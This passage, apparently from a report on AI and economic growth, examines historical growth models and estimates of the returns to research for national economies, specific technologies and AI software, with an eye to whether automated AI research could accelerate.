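| Mode | Doubling time | Largest component from |
|---|---|---|
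| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

This fit has an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004 on Hanson's data. But his model has eight free parameters and a hyperbola has only two or three, so a closer fit is unsurprising.

In Hanson's model the modes overlap, and the transition from farming to industry is so gradual that the economy doubles only about every 15 years around 2000, although the industrial mode by itself doubles every 6.3 years. At the crossover in 2020, the model predicts growth halfway between the rates of the two modes, or about 5.5% a year. In Roodman's series, output grew by 3.6% a year between 2010 and 2019. The two series aren't fully comparable, because De Long, whose estimates Hanson used, added an allowance for better and more varied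 goods worth about 0.7 percentage points a year after 1800. But even with that allowance, Hanson's model also overestimated recent growth by a wide margin.

Each mode in Hanson's table doubled between 150 and 240 times as fast as its predecessor. If a fourth mode sped up by the same factor over the industrial mode, it would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In the December 2000 version, Hanson writes of days. The narrow range comes from just three ratios, one of which compares the growth of the hunting economy with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years. The start date of the fourth mode is even less certain. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings of output as one of the two modes before it, the fourth would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Other ways of counting give dates from 2067 to 2120.

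In a critique of this literature, Ben Garfinkel doubts that any equation with one variable and a few stable parameters can describe ten thousand years of such varied history. He cites radiocarbon evidence that farming set off separate accelerations in different regions at different times. He considers several alternatives to a hyperbola, including Hanson's, and thinks it most likely that growth within each era stayed below some rough upper limit but otherwise followed no clean pattern. He also argues that Kremer's regressions only confirm that population growth has increased, which we already knew.

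Roodman replied to Garfinkel in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity*. Garfinkel tests whether the growth rate was proportional to output (B = 1) and rejects it. But any B above zero leads to a singularity, so Roodman thinks this refutes only Kremer's particular value. He also defends Kremer's regressions because Kremer checked whether his errors were independent, which they usually aren't when the model is wrong.

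Roodman partly agrees on the main point. He wanted to know whether the industrial revolution could be noise around a smooth acceleration, and found that within his model it could not. He accepts that growth may accelerate in episodes and that the episodes may all be in the past. But he denies that a series of jumps makes an explosion less likely. If faster growth modes kept following at ever shorter intervals after Hanson's next one, the sequence would itself lead to a singularity. Roodman also knows of no simple equation that generates such episodes. Hanson suggests that a new mode becomes possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, but he doesn't estimate this mechanism.

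The disagreement matters for AI because a smooth curve implies that growth accelerates as the economy gets larger, and will do so again if the same feedback holds. If the jumps in growth instead had specific causes, such as the domestication of crops, a forecaster needs a separate reason to think that AI will cause another.

### How historians and economists built the early figures

Choosing between these accounts requires good data from before 1700, and there is very little. Ancient Rome and China held censuses, and archaeologists can estimate how many people a given kind of agriculture could feed. Published estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate, because authors have copied and adjusted each other's figures. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, whose atlas supplies most of the population figures between 10,000 BCE and 1900,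 said they did "not often" pull numbers out of the sky. The climate modellers behind the HYDE database put the uncertainty at 100% for 10,000 BCE, 75% for the year 1 and 25% for 1700.

The figures for output are weaker still, because they are population multiplied by an assumed income. Roodman sets income at $400 per person in 10,000 BCE. He assumes that income rose and fell with population between the few later dates for which the economic historian Angus Maddison made estimates. After the Black Death, European incomes probably rose because fewer people shared the land, but in Roodman's series world income per person falls. De Long had instead inferred early incomes from population growth, using the relationship between the two in the 19th and early 20th centuries. His method gives a marked rise in income between the years 1 and 1000, where Maddison later estimated a slight fall. A fit to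 GWP before 1500 is therefore largely a second fit to population. It can't confirm Kremer's assumption of subsistence incomes, because the series is already built on something close to that assumption.

Hanson's earliest figures are also questionable. For the period between 1 million and 500,000 BCE, he uses an estimate of half a million people by the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman multiplied the population density by the land area in Weiss's paper and got 9.65 million. When Roodman wrote to him about the discrepancy, Weiss readily assumed that his own paper contained a mistake.

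To address doubts about the data, Roodman changes the figures and fits the equation again. Raising every figure by its HYDE uncertainty, which almost triples the oldest and barely changes recent ones, moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2043. Lowering them in the same way moves it to 2050. The date is therefore robust to a bias in one direction. The test is less informative about errors in the shape of the series, such as a spurious rise between 500 and 1500, and the dispute between curves and jumps is about shape. The overall acceleration is much more certain. Even if the figure for 10,000 BCE is wrong by a factor of ten, the economy took far longer to double in ancient times than it does now.

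In newer work, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimate English productivity from 1250 to 1870, allowing for the effect of plagues on wages. They find no growth before 1600 and then a slow, sustained rise that started well before the industrial revolution. The long stagnation and fairly abrupt start fit Garfinkel's account better than they fit a smooth acceleration. A defender of the curve can reply that England had a tiny share of the world's people and that Kremer's argument concerns everyone who could exchange ideas. Also, with Roodman's parameters, the curve predicts that world output grew by under 0.3% a year in 1300, and local shocks could easily have hidden growth that slow. So the English evidence counts against the idea that each country followed a hyperbola, but it can't settle the question for the world.

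### The missing link from output to people

In Kremer's loop, more output led to more people, because more food meant more surviving children. This step stopped working in the 20th century. As countries grew richer, families had fewer children, which demographers call the demographic transition. Worldwide, the average number of births per woman fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman follows the economist Oded Galor, who argues that better technology made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

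Without this step, research effort no longer rises with technology, and the previous section's equations for human researchers apply. Those equations have no blow-up. The demographic transition explains why population left von Foerster's curve and gives a reason to expect output to leave it too. World output has slowed much less than population so far, but part of its growth comes from countries such as China catching up with richer ones, which can't go on forever. Roodman's equation for GWP contains no population term, so it extrapolates as if the old loop were still intact. When he fits the equation to population alone, the median explosion date moves to 2175, with a standard error of 48 years.

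Roodman replies that history contains other slowdowns that each ended in a burst of innovation. He adds that steady growth is harder to explain than acceleration. In standard models it appears only if the modeller assumes that some input grows at a constant rate, and population, the most natural candidate, hasn't. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at much the same pace. In Jones's accounting, growth since the 1950s has stayed steady by relying on temporary sources such as longer schooling, and it should eventually slow unless something replaces them.

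Tom Davidson argues in a 2021 report on explosive growth that AI could restore the missing step. If machines can do the work of people, including research, an economy can use its output to build more workers, as in the machine economy of the previous section.

The pre-modern record is an imperfect guide to such an economy. The restored loop could run much faster than the old one, because a machine may take weeks to build while a child takes many years to become a worker. But people could do every task in the old economy, and machines that can do only some tasks would restore the loop only in part. Both differences change the speed, so we can't infer anything about an explosion driven by AI from a date such as 2047, even if Roodman's equation describes the past well.

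The exponent might transfer to models of AI takeoff better than the date. Roodman's estimate of B converts to a β of about 0.8, with a standard error of about 0.2, if technology is total factor productivity, the other inputs together have constant returns, and research effort is the amount of output spent on research. With the same definition of effort, American data for 1930 to 2015 give a β of 4.0. Growth explodes at either value in Roodman's five-input economy, where any β below 10 is enough because output is reinvested in every input except natural resources. But with fixed compute and λ = 1, progress in AI software would accelerate if β were 0.8 and slow down if it were 4.0.

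## What do national research and productivity data say about the returns to research?

National statistics record research effort and productivity separately, so a forecaster can estimate the returns to research, r, for a whole economy. American data since the 1930s give an r between 0.3 and 0.4, well below 1, the value above which automated research with fixed compute would accelerate. The same method gives about 5 for computer chips. Economists disagree about what the low national figure means, and some doubt that ideas are getting harder to find.

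### More researchers but no faster growth

In Romer's model, five times as many researchers produce five times the growth rate. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) compared this prediction with data from rich countries. The number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. In Japan the number rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987, and it also rose steeply in France and Germany. But growth in total factor productivity (TFP) showed no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

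American income per person had grown steadily for much longer. A constant growth rate fitted to the years from 1880 to 1929 and extended to 1987 overestimates income by only about 5%. But annual growth is noisy, so the 95% confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 is wide, running from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. Growth might therefore have doubled without the test detecting it, but Romer's model predicts a much larger increase.

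Ideas cross borders, so a single country may be the wrong unit for this comparison. Jones replied that adding the four countries together doesn't change the result, because research effort rose in all of them. Romer's equation could still fit the data if some outside force reduced the productivity of research at just the right pace. Jones considered this assumption ad hoc and instead allowed β to be above zero. His test is strong evidence against a β of zero, but it doesn't measure how large β is.

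### Estimating r from two growth rates

Write g_A for the growth rate of technology and g_E for that of research effort. Taking logarithms of g_A = θ · E^λ · A^(−β) and differentiating with respect to time gives

(dg_A/dt) / g_A = λ · g_E − β · g_A

On a steady growth path the left-hand side is zero, which leaves the ratio introduced earlier:

r = λ/β = g_A / g_E

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) reports that US research effort has risen by a factor of 23 since the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP has grown by an average of about 1.65% a year. Dividing TFP growth by the growth in research effort gives r = 0.38.

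The American economy wasn't quite on a steady path, because the TFP growth rate fell by about 0.8% of its value each year. Including this decline in the full equation, and assuming λ = 1 as Bloom and colleagues do, gives β = (4.3 + 0.8) / 1.65 = 3.1. The returns to research are then 1/3.1, or 0.32.

Even this path relied on a temporary source of growth. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers doing research tripled between 1950 and 1993, from about 0.25% to over 0.75%. This makes the estimate of r only slightly less reliable, because an economy with a β of about 3 adjusts to a new growth rate of research effort within a few decades. But a forecaster can't assume that human research effort will keep growing by 4.3% a year.

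### How to count researchers

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average wage of highly educated workers, which gives roughly the number of researchers the budget could hire. Without this step, rising wages alone would make research appear less productive, because a laboratory with the same staff costs more every year.

For the whole economy, they measure spending as investment in intellectual property products, a national accounts category that includes R&D, software and artistic works. A direct count of American researchers gives a very similar series. Broader measures that include researchers in other rich countries show a comparable or larger decline in research productivity.

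Research productivity here means the growth rate of technology divided by research effort. It is constant in Romer's model, but in the American data it fell by a factor of 41, or 5.1% a year. At that rate, the United States has to double its research effort about every 13 years to keep growth constant.

### Chips, crops, medicine and firms

A national average could decline even if research on each product were as productive as ever, so Bloom and colleagues also examined individual technologies. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is growth of 35% a year, a pace that hardly changed between 1971 and 2014. Over the same period, research effort at chip makers and their equipment suppliers rose by a factor of 18, so research productivity fell by the same factor.

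The size of the fall in research productivity depends on whose research is counted and how progress is measured. Counting only Intel's research budget gives a fall by a factor of 347, mainly because Intel was tiny in 1971. The fall is only a factor of 5 if progress is measured by the semiconductor industry's TFP and research on equipment is left out.

For crops, progress means higher yields per acre. Research on better corn seed rose by a factor of 23 between 1969 and 2009, but yields did not grow any faster, so research productivity fell by a factor of 52. Counting research on crop protection, such as pesticides, reduces the fall to a factor of 12. Cotton's research productivity, by contrast, rose by 1.3% a year when crop protection is included.

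Spending by disease is hard to find, so for medicine they counted scientific publications and clinical trials. They measured progress as the years of life saved by lower mortality from a disease. Publications on heart disease rose about fivefold, and the years of life saved per publication fell by a similar factor. When only clinical trials are counted, the rise and the fall are both about 25-fold. Cancer research became more productive until the mid-1980s and then less productive. By the end of the period, it saved only slightly fewer years of life per publication than at the start.

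Finally, they looked at 469 listed American companies with three decades of data. Research effort rose by a factor of 3.8, while sales growth per unit of effort fell by a factor of 9.2. Some of this fall is probably due to the companies aging, since young companies tend to grow faster. In census data on manufacturers, research productivity fell by 7.8% a year, or by 6.0% when effort is measured by the number of scientists. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) also found a decline among firms in China and Germany.

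The table gives Bloom and colleagues' values of β, which they calculate by dividing the annual fall in research productivity by the growth rate of technology. The last column adds the implied r.

| Case | Period | Annual fall in research productivity | β | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 5.1% | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | 6.8% | 0.2 | 5 |
| Semiconductor TFP | 1975–2011 | 5.6% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
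| Corn, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 9.9% | 7.2 | 0.14 |
| Corn, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 6.2% | 4.5 | 0.22 |
| Soybeans, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 7.3% | 6.3 | 0.16 |
| Wheat, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 6.1% | 6.8 | 0.15 |
| Cotton, seeds only | 1969–2009 | 3.4% | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 11.1% | 1.1 | 0.9 |

These values of β assume λ = 1. If λ is lower and growth is steady, the β column shows β/λ instead, so the values of r still hold. The medical cases have no β because years of life saved don't grow exponentially.

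Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, also interprets the evidence as showing that improving technology takes more and more research in very different fields. But that finding is consistent with values of r from 0.14 to 5, a range that includes the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

### Why chips and the whole economy differ so much

Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the lower β because they improved much more. Transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in 43 years, while research effort doubled just over four times, and dividing the first number by the second gives an r of about 5. Each doubling of the transistor count reduced research productivity by 13%, whereas each doubling of American TFP, at β = 3.1, would reduce it by 88%.

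Part of the gap comes from the choice of units. A chip with twice as many transistors isn't twice as useful, and measuring progress by the industry's TFP halves r to 2.5. Chips are also a small part of the economy. If an industry produces 1% of national output, TFP growth of 14% a year in that industry adds only 0.14 percentage points to national TFP growth. National research spending also includes work that hardly appears in TFP, such as research on drugs that help retired people live longer.

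Bloom and colleagues point out that a low β also attracts research. If doubling the effort brings five doublings of the technology, companies have good reason to keep raising their research budgets. This makes Moore's law a poor guide to an average field, since people know and study it because progress continued for so long. Bui (2025), *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a slide presentation about the paper, suggests that established technologies may in turn be a poor guide to young ones such as AI, where research might still be getting more productive.

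### What a low r implies if AI automates only research

If AI did all American research while compute and other inputs stayed fixed, then with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 the feedback exponent ε would be −2.1. Technology would still improve, but each improvement would slow the next.

This still allows a considerable boom. If the AI systems supply ten times the human research effort on the first day, TFP growth jumps from 1.65% to 16.5% a year. Under the formula for A(t), growth then falls to 3.7% after ten years and returns to 1.65% after 26 years. By then technology has reached three times its starting level, compared with about 1.5 times if it had grown by 1.65% a year throughout. In this model, research can speed up tenfold without causing an explosion.

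The calculation assumes that a 1% rise in TFP gives 1% more AI research effort. TFP averages over haircuts, farming and everything else, whereas AI research depends on a few technologies that may improve much faster. Suppose research effort is proportional to A^k instead of A. Putting this into the idea production function makes the growth rate of technology proportional to A^(kλ − β), so progress accelerates if

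k · r > 1

With r = 0.32, k would have to exceed 3.1. The national data contain no information about k, because people did the research. For a takeoff driven by software alone, estimating r from data on software itself is therefore better, since there E = cA and k is 1. If machines also make all the goods, including more machines, output can explode even at the national value of β.

### Does research spread over more products?

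Some economists accept Jones's evidence but explain it without harder ideas. A larger economy has more products, so a growing number of researchers may leave the number working on each product unchanged. Peter Howitt and Pietro Peretto are among those who built this into models in the tradition of Joseph Schumpeter, who described growth as the replacement of old products by new ones. If N is the number of products, a simple version is

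g_A = θ · (E/N)^λ

β is zero here. If N grows in proportion to the economy, the growth rate depends on the share of resources that goes into research and not on the total number of researchers. Dividing national growth rates then still gives a low r, but this r has nothing to do with how hard ideas are to find.

The difference could matter a great deal for automated research. If AI multiplies research effort while the number of products (N) stays fixed, the feedback exponent is λ, and progress accelerates from the start. If companies launch new products as fast as they add AI researchers, research effort per product (E/N) stays constant and growth doesn't rise. We can't infer from the historical data how N would respond, because research effort and the size of the economy grew together.

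Howitt and Joonkyung Ha tested the two theories on American data. In the semi-endogenous model, TFP growth should eventually decline when research effort grows more slowly. They argued that the growth of research effort had slowed since the 1950s without a matching decline in TFP growth. The two theories fitted the path of TFP about equally well, but the Schumpeterian one better predicted TFP growth outside the sample. Jakob Madsen also found support for the Schumpeterian theory in long-run data on rich countries.

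Later tests by Peter Kruse-Andersen and Dierk Herzer favour the semi-endogenous model. Kruse-Andersen's American data run to 2014, so they include the productivity slowdown after 2005. The result may well depend on the sample period, because a semi-endogenous economy with a low β can take centuries to respond to slower growth in research effort. If β is low, a few decades of steady TFP growth are consistent with both theories.

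Bloom and colleagues' case studies are a more direct test because they hold the product roughly fixed. Research effort on corn seed and computer chips rose steeply but growth did not, which contradicts the idea that research productivity is constant for each product. A Schumpeterian could reply that the chip industry now makes many more kinds of chip. That might explain some of the 18-fold rise in research effort on chips, but it is a less convincing explanation for the 23-fold rise on corn seed, where progress is measured by yield per acre.

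### Percentages or absolute gains?

Bloom and colleagues count ideas as getting harder to find when the same number of researchers produces a falling percentage growth rate. A comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether proportional growth is the right benchmark. An essay published by the OECD uses American corn to illustrate the problem. Between 1980 and 2008, total agricultural research stayed roughly constant and yields rose by about 1.5 bushels per acre a year. As yields went from roughly 100 to 150 bushels, annual growth slowed from 1.5% to 1.0%. Research therefore became less productive by the percentage benchmark, though it added as many bushels per acre each year as before.

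Thomas Philippon argues more broadly that TFP grows by a roughly constant amount each year, so new ideas add to existing technology instead of multiplying it. If he is right, a slowly falling growth rate needs no special explanation.

The idea production function can express both benchmarks. Past discoveries lower the percentage growth rate of ideas if β exceeds 0, but they lower the absolute flow of new ideas only if β exceeds 1.

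American research as a whole has become less productive by either standard, since its β is 3.1. Even if TFP gained the same amount every year, research effort rose 23-fold, so each researcher added far less than before. The decline in medical research is also absolute, because it is measured in years of life saved. In chips, by contrast, transistor counts rose by a factor of about three million while research effort rose by a factor of 18, so each researcher now adds far more transistors than in 1971.

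The absolute benchmark is the relevant one for a takeoff, because with λ = 1 the threshold for acceleration is also β = 1. The finding that "ideas are getting harder to find", in Bloom and colleagues' sense, implies only that β is above zero, so it doesn't settle the question of acceleration.

### More ideas but less growth

All of these estimates infer the number of new ideas from their effect on productivity. Teresa Fort and her co-authors measure ideas and growth separately in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). They linked census records to patents for every American firm that patented over more than four decades. They found that patents per researcher went up, with little evidence of a general decline in high-quality patents. The relationship between a firm's patents and its growth was fairly stable, but the part of firms' growth unrelated to patenting declined.

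Marginal Revolution's *Growth is getting harder to find, not ideas* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a revised version. In that version, a 1% increase in a firm's R&D raises its patents by at least as much as it used to. The percentage increase in patents is a firm-level counterpart of λ, so the returns to extra effort at a given moment don't seem to have collapsed.

A patent is an absolute addition to the stock of ideas. If A is the number of patented ideas and λ = 1, rising patents per researcher imply a β below 1, whereas the β for national TFP is 3.1. Both results can hold if each idea now adds a smaller percentage to productivity, or if something unrelated to research has slowed growth. Firms may also have started to patent more of what they invent, so patents per researcher could rise even if researchers were no more inventive. Bui mentions "defensive R&D", in which established companies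 build up thickets of patents to keep rivals out.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* also contradicts the idea of a general decline. In census data on American manufacturers, the output a firm gained from an extra dollar of R&D rose between 1976 and 2018. But firms' innovations became obsolete faster, because rivals displaced them more often. A firm can earn a return on its research by taking customers from competitors, even if national productivity hardly changes, so a high return for the firm is consistent with a low r for the country.

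If Fort and her co-authors are right, the national r is a poor measure of how research itself responds to more effort. AI developers can measure their software's performance directly, so a slowdown elsewhere in the economy need not affect their progress. A forecast that applies an r of 0.32 to them would then be too pessimistic about software. It might also be too optimistic about the economy, since automating research would produce more ideas without removing whatever has been slowing growth.

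### How large would the measurement errors have to be?

Statisticians may well underestimate productivity growth, for example because they miss improvements in the quality of goods. Bloom and colleagues reply that a constant error can't explain their result. In many of their cases, research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years. For research productivity to have stayed constant, the true growth rate would have had to double just as often, and nobody has observed growth accelerating anywhere near that fast.

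This is a good defence of the claim that research productivity is falling, but the estimate of r still depends on how TFP growth is measured. If true TFP growth was one percentage point higher than measured throughout the period, the ratio of growth rates rises from 0.38 to 0.62. The estimate could also be too high. If new ideas account for only 1.0 of every 1.3 points of TFP growth, as in Jones's breakdown, r falls to about 0.3.

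Research effort is just as difficult to measure. It is calculated by dividing research spending by the average wage of educated workers, which may be the wrong price for a researcher. If the right price rose one percentage point a year faster than that average, Bloom and colleagues' β for the whole economy would drop from 3.1 to 2.5 and r would rise to 0.40. Cheaper equipment has the opposite effect. A laboratory that spends half its budget on computers gets far more computing for its money than it did in 1970, but dividing by wages misses this gain. True research effort then grew faster than measured, and r is lower.

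The early records are probably the weakest part of the series. In the 1930s, much invention took place in workshops and on factory floors that no R&D survey covered. If true research effort in the 1930s was three times the recorded amount, it has since grown by 2.8% a year instead of 4.3%, and r is 0.59.

Any of these corrections could change a forecast considerably, but only a very large one would bring the national r up to 1 on its own. Effort grew at 4.3% a year, so TFP would have to have grown just as fast, more than two and a half times the measured rate. Alternatively, the records for the 1930s would have to omit about six sevenths of all research. Smaller errors in both series could add up to the same result, but only if correcting each of them raised r.

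## What do the data on AI software say about the returns to research?

The efficiency of AI software has doubled about as often as the research effort behind it. That puts the returns to research, r, close to 1, far above the 0.32 for the American economy as a whole. If r is above 1, fully automated research would accelerate with fixed compute, but the measurement errors are so large that the true value could be on either side of 1. AI companies don't publish much of the data that would narrow the range. The equation was also written for national economies and may describe AI research badly even with perfect data.

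### How researchers measure software efficiency

The most direct method is to fix a level of performance and track how much compute developers need to reach it. OpenAI did this for image recognition and found that the training compute needed fell by a factor of 44 between 2012 and 2019. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) compares this result with measurements for other tasks.

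| Task | What became more efficient | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Training | 16 months |
| Image recognition | Running the system | 15 months |
| Translation | Training | 4 to 6 months |
| Go | Training | 4 months |
| Dota, a video game | Training | 25 days |
| Atari games | Use of training data | 10 to 18 months |
| Language models | Training | 8 months |
| Language models | Cost of running the system | 3.6 months |

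The figures for translation, Go and Dota come from rougher analyses of short periods. Eth and Davidson give most weight to language models, which they consider the most likely basis for automated researchers. The 8-month estimate for training has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. It excludes improvements that developers make to a finished base model, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, and "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools or work in steps. One such improvement often raises performance as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. The 3.6-month estimate for running costs is probably too short, because cheaper chips and thinner profit margins also lower prices. Eth and Davidson choose a value between the two estimates and assume that both kinds of efficiency double every six months, which means they quadruple every year.

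AI may also be an unusually productive field, since people study and invest in the technologies that keep improving, as they did with computer chips. In a survey of algorithms from across computer science, nearly half of the classes showed basically no gain in efficiency over several decades, at least on very large problems. About a quarter doubled in efficiency every one to three years, and another quarter doubled more than once a year.

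Researchers usually estimate the software efficiency of language models by working out how much of the gain in capability the extra compute alone would have produced, then attributing the rest to better software. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to the way economists calculate total factor productivity. Any error in the compute figures carries over into the software estimate, and those figures have been uncertain for models released since 2024.

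The best-known estimate of growth in AI training efficiency covers only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024, Anson Ho and co-authors found that pretraining efficiency had tripled each year. For the "whole stack", which includes the later stages, Parker Whitfill and co-authors estimated 3.5x a year in 2025 (a doubling time of 6.6 months), and Ho estimated 10x a year in February 2026 (3.6 months). The gap between these two estimates might reflect a real acceleration, since developers have learned to train "reasoning" models that work through a problem at length before answering, but it might equally come from differences in method.

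### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates treat software efficiency, A, as a single number that multiplies training compute, T, so that capability depends on A · T. Hans Gundlach and co-authors showed in 2025 that this is wrong for language models, because pretraining efficiency improved by 1.5x a year at small scale but by 2.5x a year at the scale of the leading models. Some of the measured progress at the frontier therefore probably depended on training runs getting larger.

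Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which capability equals min(A, T) · T, where A is the level of algorithms and T is the amount of compute. While A is below T, better algorithms raise capability in proportion. Once A reaches T, further discoveries add nothing until compute grows. A forecaster with data only from years of rapid compute growth would see steady algorithmic progress and wrongly expect it to continue on a fixed stock of chips.

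Incentives may partly explain the bias towards large scale, though. A lab whose compute triples every year has little reason to look for algorithms that get more out of a small training run. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers, human or artificial, would look for such algorithms if compute stopped growing, as academic groups already do to some extent. Past data can't show how productive that search would be, because the leading labs have never had to rely on it.

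### Counting researchers, chips and money

AI research uses people, compute for experiments and, increasingly, compute for running AI systems that help with the research. Cunningham and colleagues combine the growth rates of these inputs into one:

g_E = S_L · g_L + S_X · g_X + S_K · g_K

L is the number of researchers, X is compute for experiments, and K is compute for AI assistants. Each S is the share of the research budget that goes to that input. These shares are valid weights if a lab spends its money where it helps most. If an extra dollar on chips produced more progress than an extra dollar on salaries, the lab would buy more chips until the two produced the same amount. At that point, an input's share of the budget also measures how strongly research effort responds to that input.

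Ho and Whitfill applied this idea to OpenAI in November 2025, leaving out AI assistants. In 2024 the company spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute made up 59% of the total. A more detailed calculation that includes equity pay gives about 75%, and they settled on 67%. OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold a year and its staff 2.3-fold, so research effort grew 3.2-fold. They assume that efficiency tripled each year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by the logarithm of research effort growth gives r = 0.96.

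Cunningham and colleagues do a similar calculation for the leading labs as a group. Staff numbers grew two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips grew 3.3-fold, so they assume that research effort and efficiency both tripled, which gives r = 1. The next table shows how much this estimate depends on the choice of data series.

| Annual growth in efficiency | r if effort doubles each year | r if effort triples each year |
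|---|---|---|
| 1.5x (pretraining, small scale) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5x (pretraining, leading scale) | 1.3 | 0.83 |
| 3x (pretraining) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5x (whole stack) | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 10x (whole stack) | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Even a single row involves a lot of uncertainty. If we knew for certain that effort tripled every year, the confidence interval for the training efficiency of language models would still imply an r anywhere from 0.54 to 1.5.

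The labs could reduce this uncertainty considerably by publishing data on their research inputs over time. Outsiders can estimate total staff, but not how many are researchers. One estimate is that OpenAI used 90% of its 2024 research and development compute for experiments and only 10% for the final training of released models, but no lab publishes a detailed breakdown over time. Estimates of research spending exist for several companies, but also not as a time series. A series in dollars would also need a price index for AI research, which nobody has. General indices don't help, because compute gets cheaper every year while salaries don't.

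Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much compute labs use to run AI assistants for research, although this may now be the fastest-growing research input. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding assistants had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less to grow that much, but OpenAI didn't say whether it is now substantial. Li and colleagues quote another OpenAI figure, for mid-August, of 3.1 workdays of agent activity for every human workday. They caution that this measures activity, not effective research effort. If AI assistants add a lot of effective effort, total effort is growing much faster than in 2024, and a forecaster can't combine recent efficiency gains with older staffing data.

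### Chess engines, solvers and image recognition

The best data on both inputs and outputs come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. Its developers estimate how much each improvement raises the program's Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, which gives a detailed series for A. It measured research effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes.

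The estimate is r = 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, or a 95% interval of roughly 0.54 to 1.12. Unlike most AI series, this one measures how efficiently the program runs, which is what E = cA requires. The measure of effort, the number of tests, is less satisfactory. If developers came to run more tests per idea, human thought grew more slowly than the number of tests, and its returns are higher than 0.83.

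Epoch AI also estimated r for four other kinds of software: SAT solvers, which check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once; linear programming solvers, which find the best plan under a set of linear constraints; image recognition; and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. For each, the only output data are an average growth rate over several years. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of different authors publishing on the subject.

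A single growth rate can't determine the parameters, so Epoch AI used Bayesian inference, starting from a broad range of plausible values and giving more weight to those that fitted the observed growth. The median for r exceeds 1 in all four cases, but never by a statistically significant margin. With one data point, the result depends heavily on the starting range, and there is no way to test whether the equation fits. Epoch AI therefore puts more weight on the chess result. Its median r for the whole American economy is only 0.25, so it still finds software much more responsive to research than the average industry.

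In 2025, Ho and Whitfill used the same method for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, measuring effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates are again above 1. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its entire 90% credible interval is above 1. But the estimates are very uncertain, and as a group they include values both above and below 1.

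Eth and Davidson are more confident. They conclude that software efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which means r is above 1. With their figure of fourfold annual growth in efficiency, r is between 1.3 and 2 if the number of researchers doubles or triples each year. However, this calculation attributes all of the progress to researchers, leaving out the contribution of the growing amount of compute for their experiments.

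### From 1.4 to 1.2 in five adjustments

A raw ratio from human research may not apply to AI systems working with fixed compute. In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden try to correct for the differences. They start with a raw estimate of 1.4, which comes from comparing the training efficiency of image recognition with the number of researchers.

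| Adjustment | Change | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | | 1.4 |
| AI researchers become more capable, not just more numerous | × 2 | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after pretraining | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stops growing | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment has the largest effect. When training becomes twice as efficient, a developer can train a better model with the same chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate how many doublings of the number of AI researchers would be as useful as this doubling in efficiency. Small machine-learning experiments suggest 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. They choose 2, which is the k of the national calculation, where research effort was proportional to A^k. The conversion assumes that enough weak researchers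 can replace a strong one, which Tadepalli disputes. The second adjustment, whose size is a judgement, adds gains from fine-tuning, prompting and scaffolding, which the image-recognition data leave out.

The next two corrections account for growing compute, which made past researchers look more productive than they were. Researchers could run more experiments every year, which would stop if compute were fixed. Forethought reduces its estimate by only a quarter for this, because the most important experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models. Those runs have grown along with the supply of chips, so labs could not do many more such experiments than before. Larger hardware also opened up areas of research where nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. To remove this effect, Davidson and Houlden compare OpenAI's doubling time of 16 months, measured at a fixed level of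 performance, with Epoch AI's 9 months.

Finally, they expect r to decline as software approaches its limits, which they put about ten orders of magnitude away. They assume each tenfold improvement lowers r by 0.17, so that it reaches zero at those limits, and they allow for three such improvements by 2030.

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, which is the median of 1.2 divided and multiplied by three. The authors assign equal probability to equal percentage changes within this range, which gives a probability of about 60% that r exceeds 1. The bounds express their uncertainty and don't come from a statistical test.

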